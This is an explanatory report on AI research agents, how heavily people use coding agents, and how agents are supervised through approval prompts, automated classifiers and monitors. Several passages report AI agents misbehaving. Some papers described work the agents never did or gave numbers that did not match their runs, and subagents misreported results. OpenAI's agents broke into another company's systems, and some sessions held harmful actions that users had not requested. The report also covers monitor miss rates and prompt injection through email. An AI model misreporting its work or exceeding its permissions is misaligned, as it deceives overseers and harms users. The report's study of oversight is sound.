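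Edison has since rebuilt the agent. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) describes a persistent agent that discusses the approach with the scientist, accepts corrections during the work and may email about a relevant new paper a day after giving its answer. Drug companies can have it run continuously on their internal data. The old version accepted one prompt and no guidance after it. When someone asked the old version whether it was safe to take two allergy tablets in a day, it built a model of how the body processes the drug from patents and clinical trials. The new version can correct its course earlier, but all the accuracy figures come from the old one.

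### Six days on an open question

Kosmos starts with data that someone has already collected and cleaned. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a harder task, in which the agent also had to design the study. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Each group wrote down its central research question without hinting at an approach. An agent then had six days to write its own paper on the question. Members of the group, who had spent months on the same problem, graded it as they would a conference submission.

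One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the kind of data reaching a model has changed since the model was set up. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness, with $3,000 for model calls, rented graphics processors and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

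The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, abandoned them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. In the study on changing data, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The agent in the persona study had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

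Both agents sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but listed them among dozens of minor ones. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although they had the time and money to do so. One had used just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40 percent. A human researcher in that position would probably have tried something else.

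To test whether OpenClaw had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It also failed to make an original contribution. It did find a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

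The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and already had their own solutions in mind. Several of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the agents' own reviewers rejected the drafts too, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The result is good evidence about how these models perform on questions of this kind, but weaker evidence about research that consists of improving a known measure. Agents have already beaten human experts at such research, which may be a large part of the work at AI laboratories.

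Kirgis and colleagues found no invented results in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught every case. A larger test had worse results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The fields included plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science, which rely heavily on computer simulation. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each.

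None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a check of their integrity. Most often, the paper described work that the agent had never done or included numbers that didn't match the records of the run. Meeting every condition is a strict standard that some decent papers might miss. The integrity failures are more serious, because a reader who sees only the paper can't detect them. They also take less work to find, since a second agent or a program can compare a paper with the log of the run before any scientist spends time on it.

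### Paying for attempts that fail

In mathematics, a computer can do all the checking. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a September test by the research organisation, which tracks AI progress. The test consists of 68 conjectures from the hundreds of open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of these problems, chose ones he considered both difficult and important.

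An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean breaks a proof into steps small enough for a program to check one by one, so a wrong proof does not pass. The agent has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 papers. It works until it has a valid proof or has used up $300 or 72 hours.

Epoch tested five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It settled two of the 68 conjectures, for $218 and $247, in about 15 and 16 hours. Epoch then made further attempts with the same model, larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five. These attempts followed no fixed plan and do not count towards the model's score.

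| Problem number | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 for each of the five problems, although the table suggests that solving a serious open problem costs a few hundred dollars. The successful attempts cost at most $5,400 in total, so over 97 percent of the money went on attempts that produced nothing. Nobody knew in advance which problems could be solved. The first two were solved at every attempt, while most of the others had two to five failed attempts each.

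The scores may also understate what the model can do, because it has to translate its ideas into Lean within the same budget. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. This was mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. Epoch's limits did not apply to those proofs, so they cannot be compared with the $300 attempts.

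Failed attempts like Epoch's cost money but take hardly any of a mathematician's time, since Lean rejects bad proofs automatically. A laboratory with enough computers can therefore run thousands of them and ignore the failures. In the NeurIPS studies, someone had to read every paper to learn that it had failed, so running more attempts of that kind means more reading.

### Why checking becomes the scarce step

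Producing a research paper has become very cheap. Scientific American reports that one system, the AI Scientist, wrote a passable machine-learning paper in 15 hours for about $140, by its developers' estimate. The paper contained made-up references and duplicated figures. An expert needs about as long to review it as any other paper, or longer if every reference needs checking.

Suppose agents deliver N findings a week, a share q of them is right, and experts have H hours for checking, at c hours per finding. The number of correct findings that the experts can confirm is, on average,

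q × min(N, H/c)

Once the agents produce more findings than experts have time to check (N > H/c), more computation helps only if it improves the findings or speeds up the checks. A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on eight or nine pieces of work by its agents. If redoing each piece takes two hours, the developers' figure for an analysis, checking one finding takes about 17 hours. An expert who did nothing else could check two or three findings a week, while a single overnight run produces three or four. The report's links to code and papers shorten the work because the expert can read an analysis instead of repeating it, but the expert may then miss a mistake that a fresh analysis would have exposed.

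Conference acceptance is an unreliable measure of the quality of papers that agents write. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. Since papers now cost little to generate, a developer can also submit many and announce only those that are accepted.

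*ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a research agent and reports, based on two AI reviewing tools, that its papers meet the standard of leading AI conferences. One of these tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was the most lenient in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that human experts later rejected. *ScientistTwo* also ran accepted human papers through the same tools for comparison, which guards against a reviewer that is lenient with every paper but not against one that polished writing can mislead. The stricter AI reviewers in the Kirgis experiment were right about both rejected papers, but since neither paper was good, it is unknown whether they would have recognized a good one.

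In the experimental sciences, checking an agent's work takes experiments as well as reading. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers, argues that agents have made ideas plentiful while tests remain slow and expensive. Its main example is the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team took most of a decade to work out how certain bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. The company's agent Co-Scientist took two days to produce a list of five explanations, with the team's explanation first. Google DeepMind presents this as years saved, and with that list Penadés might well have started with the right explanation. But he could recognize it as correct only because his laboratory had already done the experiments.

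Gary Peltz at Stanford University looked for existing drugs to treat liver scarring, without knowing in advance which would work. He chose two candidates himself and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs worked and neither of his did. The result is promising, but it covers only five drugs, and it took laboratory tests to find out which ones worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still reports few AI discoveries confirmed by experiments.

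Some checks, however, take little human effort, and agents can do more of them. Formal proofs are the clearest case. Lean can verify a thousand proofs without a mathematician reading any of them, provided that each statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. For the Erdős set, Bloom reviewed each AI-translated statement, which is far less work than reviewing the proofs. People still have to understand the results and decide which of them matter. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as proofs arrive faster than people can absorb them.

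Outside mathematics, computers can easily repeat an analysis many times. Mitchener and colleagues had separate analysis agents test some of Kosmos's main claims, five times on the original data and again on data from other research groups. For a claim about ageing brain cells, all five repeats agreed with it on the original data and on a second set from mice, and four of five did on data from people with Alzheimer's disease. Repeats on the original data can catch coding errors but will reproduce any flaw in the data. Repeats on new data are much stronger evidence, though these agents came from the same company as Kosmos and may miss the same errors.

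Automated laboratories could also make physical experiments cheaper. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, says they suit only some fields and are still expensive. They also can't make cells grow faster. Comparing CDO1, the gene that Kosmos linked to radiation, with 10,000 randomly drawn genes took little computation. To learn whether the gene changes how cells respond to radiation, someone has to alter it in living cells, irradiate them and wait for the results.

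## How long agents run and how closely people check them

Kosmos works for up to 12 hours before a scientist sees its report, but few people leave an agent alone for that long. OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies in 2026 based on their records of how people use their programming agents. Most runs are short and most users run one agent at a time, while a small group of heavy users, including many of OpenAI's staff, runs several at once.

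### Who uses Codex, and how much

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, using data up to 11 June 2026. It compared people with personal accounts, people in organizations with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI's workers can use as much AI as they like and are trained to use it, so they are a poor guide to the typical company. All six authors were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI, which sells Codex.

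Language models sorted users' requests by subject and estimated how much work each one involved. The researchers saw only the combined results, not the messages themselves. Some Codex use is ordinary conversation and some ChatGPT use is agent work, since about 60 percent of Codex runs used an outside tool, as did 22 percent of ChatGPT's replies.

| | Personal accounts | Organizations | OpenAI workers |
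|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens (Codex and ChatGPT together) | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who had two or more agents running at once in the past week | 36.1% | 32.6% | 89.3% |

The first two rows make it possible to compare a Codex user with a ChatGPT user. Let f be the share of active users who used Codex, g the share who used ChatGPT, and s the share of output tokens that came from Codex. The average Codex user's output there, divided by the average ChatGPT user's output in chat, is

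(s / f) ÷ ((1 − s) / g)

For personal accounts, s is 0.165 and f is at most 0.01. Everyone who did not use Codex must have used ChatGPT to count as active, so g is at least 0.99. The ratio is therefore at least 16.5 ÷ 0.84, or about 20. If only half a percent of users had used Codex, the ratio would be about 40. The same formula gives 8 to 10 for organizations, where Codex has spread beyond the most enthusiastic users.

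The ratio of 20 compares different groups of people. Early Codex users probably had more work for an AI system than the average ChatGPT user, so switching to an agent would not necessarily multiply a person's use by 20.

The ratio is probably too low as a measure of computation, because it counts only the tokens that the models wrote, and agents mostly read. In the Bun rewrite, the agents read about 8.6 new tokens for each one they wrote, not counting cached text. If Codex users' agents read in that proportion, and chat users write about as much as they get back, the ratio for tokens that need full computation would be nearly 100. Codex and ChatGPT may also run models of different sizes, which would change the number of operations per token.

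Total use has grown much less than use per person. Among personal accounts, Codex wrote only about 20 percent as many tokens as ChatGPT, so it raised the total by a fifth at most. In organizations, it wrote 1.7 times as many as ChatGPT. If 1 percent of people with personal accounts use Codex, more than half would have to use it as heavily as that first 1 percent for total output to rise tenfold. The number of weekly Codex users did grow more than fivefold between January and June.

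Use is also concentrated within companies. Codex accounts for 27 percent of the average organizational engineer's output tokens, but 88 percent of the output tokens of all organizational engineers combined, because engineers who use it generate far more tokens than those who don't.

At OpenAI, the median worker's monthly output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined rose at least tenfold in every department between November 2025 and June 2026. The increase was 13-fold for legal staff and more than 50-fold for researchers. The legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about a fifth of their tokens, and within another month about three quarters, while the company was running training sessions on it. These figures measure how much text and code the models produced, not how much useful work the lawyers or researchers finished.

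### Longer runs, more agents, bigger requests

On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total, which adds up the hours of agents running in parallel, was about 71 hours, or about three agents running around the clock. That total had grown by nearly 88 percent since 7 April. Running times were much lower outside OpenAI, but the 99th percentile rose by about 25 percent in organizations and 50 percent among personal accounts.

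Running time is an unreliable measure of computation. Johnston and colleagues include pauses of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses in running time, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for a test to finish counts as active even though the model computes nothing. They exclude longer pauses, most of which are waits for the user. They also exclude non-interactive runs, such as those started by a batch script, so they may miss some of the work that people watch least.

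OpenAI and its customers differ even more in how many agents they run at once. In the week before 11 June, about two thirds of outside users never ran more than one agent at a time, while 28.6 percent of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more at once at some point. Someone running five agents spends much of the day assigning tasks and reading results.

People are also asking for larger pieces of work. In December 2025, 2.1 percent of Codex users with personal accounts made at least one request in the month that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6 percent did. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35 to 70 percent.

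Part of this rise may come from heavier use, since a person who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one. But if every request had the same chance of being a day's work, users would have had to send about 14 times as many requests to explain the whole increase, so the tasks they request have probably become larger.

A small model, GPT-5 mini, estimated the hours by reading the conversations of a 0.1 percent sample of users. The team tested the model by comparing its time estimates for 1,000 programming-contest problems with the average of the five fastest human times. The correlation was 0.65, which is good enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems are short and self-contained, so the test gives little support to an estimate of eight hours for a messy office task. The study also doesn't report how many of the day-long requests the agents completed.

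### What the laboratories report about their own research

Later figures from both laboratories describe use among the people who build the models. The companies measured themselves, and outsiders cannot recalculate the results.

OpenAI reported in September that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is about 25 agent-hours per person per day. The ratio had been below one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. For comparison, the Bun rewrite, an unusually intensive project, cost about $15,000 a day at list prices.

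These agents still needed a lot of help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company also published an index of how far Claude has taken over its AI research and development. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general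 instruction while a person supervises.

By August, 26 percent of the work had reached AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, so the index describes how staff and agents divided the work. It cannot be converted into an amount of computation, and a task that Claude "leads" may be small or unimportant.

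Chan, Padarath and colleagues had proposed measures of this kind in March in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), because benchmark scores may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They also want to know whether people's ability to oversee that research keeps pace with it, and they recommend that both companies and outside organizations track the measures. So far, outsiders have had little information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most developers publish little about safety and evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to its systems and data as its employees have.

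### Three ways to supervise an agent

A person can approve each step before an agent takes it, interrupt the agent during a run, or review the work at the end. Most people combine these methods, and each catches different mistakes.

With step-by-step approval, the harness shows the user a command or file change before carrying it out, and the user allows or refuses it. This can prevent harm altogether, but the agent has to wait whenever the user is away. It also leads to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which users who have clicked "approve" many times stop reading what they approve.

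A user who relies on interruption lets the agent work and stops it when something looks wrong. This takes less effort per step and lets the user judge where the work as a whole is heading, which is rarely clear from a single command. But the user has to be watching, and may notice a mistake only after the agent has deleted a file or sent a message.

Review at the end lets the user judge the whole result, ideally with tests. But it comes too late to prevent harm along the way, and reviewers can fall behind, as they did at the software company where almost a third of code changes went without human review. Other programs can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic uses an AI reviewer on its own code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

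The laboratories' agents now take too many steps for people to approve each one. Mint also reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. At one second per decision, approving them by hand would occupy about 1,700 people full time. An automatic monitor therefore checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 of them a week for further automatic review, which passes about 50 to a person.

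Those numbers measure only what the monitors caught. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitors rarely notice when they do. Only tests with known attacks can show which is true, and these tests matter more since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents, using data from millions of interactions. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow a whole session. The rest consists of nearly a million single tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. These calls cover a wider range of uses but don't show how one action led to the next.

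The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, a figure that had hardly changed in months. Only the longest runs were growing. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and concludes that models could already work more independently than people let them. That is plausible, but growth would also look smooth if users took weeks to learn what a new model can do. A later Anthropic report says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They probably spend much of that time working back and forth with it rather than leaving it to run unattended for long periods.

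New Claude Code users mostly approved steps one by one, which was the default setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

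Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when people see a problem. But the comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the tool several times a day. These people may have worked differently from the start, so part of the change may be a difference between heavy and light users. Some people may also have switched off a default simply because they disliked it.

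Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to carry on alone. An interruption therefore shows that someone was paying attention, but it often has nothing to do with preventing harm.

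Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time and asked for approval or confirmation 11 percent of the time. These questions let a person step in when a decision is needed, but only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

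Among the tool calls from customers' own agents, 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would take four irreversible actions on average. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made all these classifications from what it could see of each call, so it could not tell whether a customer's staff checked the results later.

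### How much approval prompts catch

Newer data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026, updated in October). In auto mode, approval prompts are replaced by a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky. It checks each tool call and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In one case at Anthropic, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control because it went far beyond the request.

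Users approved 97 percent of the prompts about single actions but rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans for whole tasks. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected and doesn't by itself prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. But many users no longer wanted them, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful could run. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and two of the four combinations of tester and classifier decisions, and the other two can be calculated by subtraction.

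| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943 of the commands, or 89.6 percent, so the human approvals added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

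The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own code was at risk, and people at their own jobs may be more careful. But this does less to explain the decline over a session, because the testers' own code was never at risk at any point. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent, and Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands this one would have blocked. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's business customers, about 10 percent of sessions included at least one block.

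Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions. In a separate test with artificial attacks, the safety company Apollo Research helped Anthropic reduce the share of attacks that the classifier missed from 12 to 7 percent.

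Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour fewer prompts, because agents that do not stop can work longer and use more tokens. It still recommends that people personally check important changes to systems that customers depend on.

### Weaker oversight or better-placed attention

A favourable interpretation is that people who approve fewer steps have stopped doing something that hardly worked, and now focus on reviewing plans, more than a third of which they reject, and on runs that are going wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and does not require a person to approve each action. The tester experiment supports part of this argument, that routine approval catches little.

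The unfavourable reading is that people can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Anthropic's interruption rates come from interactive sessions, where most runs end in under a minute. Someone who starts a two-hour run and goes to a meeting neither approves the agent's actions nor is there to interrupt them. A user who constantly watches five agents can give each only a fifth of their time. In the customers' data, people are less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot.

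The increase in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of runs does not show which of these readings is right, because nobody knows how many runs needed interrupting. If experienced users also give their agents harder tasks, mistakes may have increased faster than interruptions. New users can refuse a bad step when asked to approve it, so their lower interruption rate does not mean they notice fewer mistakes.

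The favourable reading is more convincing for a programmer at the keyboard, provided that an automatic check replaces the approvals. For a background agent, it is mostly unsupported. The user can still approve the plan beforehand and review the result afterwards, but in between, the classifier checks only whether actions are dangerous, so an agent can spend six hours building the wrong thing without triggering it.

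Developers have a good deal of control over which of these situations users end up in. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capabilities. For example, Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from approving each step to auto mode for most of its individual and team customers. A developer could also have the harness stop after each hour of work, or before any irreversible action, without changing the model.

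The tester experiment could be adapted to measure how well people supervise long runs. Researchers would plant mistakes in the agents' plans, actions and finished work, then count how many the users found at each stage. Neither laboratory's figures on running time or interruption come from such a test.

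## Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots: always-on agents for the public

Programmers can usually judge what their agents produce, and often watch them work. Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI released Dots on 29 September. Both are always-on agents for the general public, who use them to sort email, fill in forms, book travel and buy things. Muse is free for most uses, and more than 10 million people set up accounts in its first six weeks. Both companies say the agents need a lot of computation, and the cost has so far limited who can use them and how much.

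### A computer for each agent

People write to Muse in its own app or on WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent has a virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres with a web browser and storage for that person's data and passwords. The user connects accounts such as email and calendar. The agent keeps working on long tasks after the user closes the app, and sends a message when something changes or it needs approval. It also stores details from earlier conversations, so it can allow for a friend's diet when it plans a dinner party.

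Dots work in much the same way. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that each has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can open the agent's computer at any time to see what it is doing, or let it control their own PC. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot found that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared an invoice and sent it once the tester approved. A user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in the office chat program Slack, because the agent keeps the same memory in both.

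OpenAI had tried something similar on programmers first. In August, Wired reported that the company was testing a persistent mode for Codex.

Google's Gemini Spark works mainly within Google's own services. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes how Spark can collect information from Gmail, enter it in a spreadsheet and keep the spreadsheet up to date while the user's phone is switched off. Like Muse and Dots, Spark runs in the cloud and asks before it spends money or sends an email.

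### What the agents may do without asking

When a Dot has no task, it can look through the connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Its tools are read-only in this mode, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or computer. In the invoice example, a Dot could find the unbilled article this way, but it would need other tools and the user's approval to send the bill.

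The read-only mode is a stronger limit than an instruction in the prompt, because the model has no tool it could use to break it. But if a prompt injection in a stranger's email ends up in the agent's notes, a later run that can send messages might follow it. Later runs therefore still need approval.

Dots come with rules about when to act and when to ask during requested work, and users can add their own. A user might require approval for every message to a client, or give the agent standing authorization to accept any meeting on a weekday afternoon.

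Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reports that Dots now ask less often about actions the user has already allowed, but still ask before important ones. A new activity view lists current tasks, recent results and what the agent is monitoring in the background, and lets the user delete tasks. In the United States, Dots can also pay for purchases, and the user confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Dots users cannot delete individual memories, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026), whereas Muse users can tell it to forget something specific.

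Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse but separately from it. Sentinel must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. SiliconANGLE explains that Sentinel checks for an existing permission that covers the action and asks the user for one when needed. Sentinel also distinguishes between reading and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

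Suppose a user has let Muse read her email but not send any, and asks it to get a refund from an airline. Muse can find the booking and draft a complaint. When it tries to send the complaint, Sentinel finds that Muse lacks permission and asks her for it. She can limit her permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Afterwards she can check a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

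Muse also never sees the passwords it uses. The virtual machine stores them separately and enters them when needed, and the payment service Link supplies a card number that works only once. A malicious website therefore can't trick the model into revealing a password. It might still trick the model into misusing an account it is already logged in to, and Sentinel has to catch such misuse.

Meta's launch statement doesn't report how often Sentinel succeeds. Asking users for approval is also a weak safeguard if they approve requests by reflex, a problem Meta's executives discussed with Axios. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed how serious the problem can be, although people may be more careful when their own money is involved.

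Checking permissions also doesn't show whether a permitted action is sensible. If the user has approved a flight to Paris on Friday, Muse can book an unnecessarily expensive one without exceeding the permissions Sentinel checks.

The agent's computer holds much of its user's private information. Meta says that it does not share conversations or data from the virtual machine with its advertising systems, and that users can opt out of having their interactions used for training. Under the original arrangement, users have to take Meta's word for this. In September the company promised a version, due later in the year, in which only the user would hold the encryption key, so that Meta could not read the data.

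### Failures and refusals

Most evidence on how well the agents work comes from the companies and from individual incidents. OpenAI measures its agents with LifeVal, a test it introduced in November whose tasks include finding and booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. OpenAI designed the test and uses it to promote its own models, so LifeVal cannot replace an outside comparison.

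Dots stumbled several times in the live demonstration at their launch, The Indian Express noted. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's core products, wrote in November that he was hearing more praise for the agents' unprompted work "after many improvements". That suggests the first version was often less helpful, though he gave no figures.

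Before Muse's British launch in November, Reuters reported that Meta employees had raised concerns about the app, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). One employee had received a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. In another case, Muse sent a message with random bank balances. Meta replied that internal testing exists to find problems before the public does. Most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

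Approval rules would probably not have prevented either incident, because they cover what the agent does to the outside world, and both incidents were messages from the agent to its user. A wrong bank balance could still do harm if the user relied on it.

Shivam reports that Meta has tested a service in which human contractors take over phone calls that Muse can't complete, for example to book an appointment or ask whether a shop has something in stock. Using contractors may give users a better result, but it makes it harder to judge what the AI system can do, and each call a contractor takes costs money. A stranger may also learn about the user's errand.

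Other companies can also block the agent. Amazon barred Muse from its marketplace, called it an unauthorized agent, and objected to how it identified itself and handled customers' login details. Meta disputed the security concerns, saying that Muse cannot see passwords. Whoever is right, a shop does not have to accept an agent just because a user has authorized it. Who is liable when a purchase goes wrong is a separate question.

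Some employers also restrict Muse because of security concerns, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, which doesn't name them. An employee who connects a work email account gives an outside company's agent access to customers' messages and confidential plans. The employer hasn't chosen the agent's permissions and may not be able to inspect its log. Anyone who can email the employee can also send text for the agent to read.

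OpenAI offers businesses a different arrangement, in which a specialist Dot has its own identity and login details and can use only the systems its task requires. The business's administrators can withdraw the Dot's access without changing an employee's account. This limits the damage if the model follows a malicious instruction, but doesn't make it less likely to follow one.

British regulators talked to Meta before the launch. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. It also changed Muse's terms and conditions after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority, which says it will watch the service closely. The Paypers' account gives no results from the monitoring, which had only just begun.

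### Who can use them, and at what price

Muse had reached the United States, Canada and Britain by the end of November. Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta had not launched it worldwide because it is "very compute-intensive to run", according to Hindustan Times' *Big tech wants everyone to use an AI agent*. In November, Forlini (2026) reported in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called Dots "on the compute heavy side".

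Most competing products keep their costs down by charging every user or admitting few people. The table gives the latest terms, from December for Dots and November for the others.

| Agent | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Adults in the US, Canada and Britain, free, with paid plans for heavier use |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Subscribers from $20 a month, worldwide |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Subscribers from $20 a month |
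| Grok Bot (SpaceX) | Subscribers from $30 a month |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Subscribers to Google's more expensive AI plans |
| Instinct (a startup of the same name) | Invited users, free |

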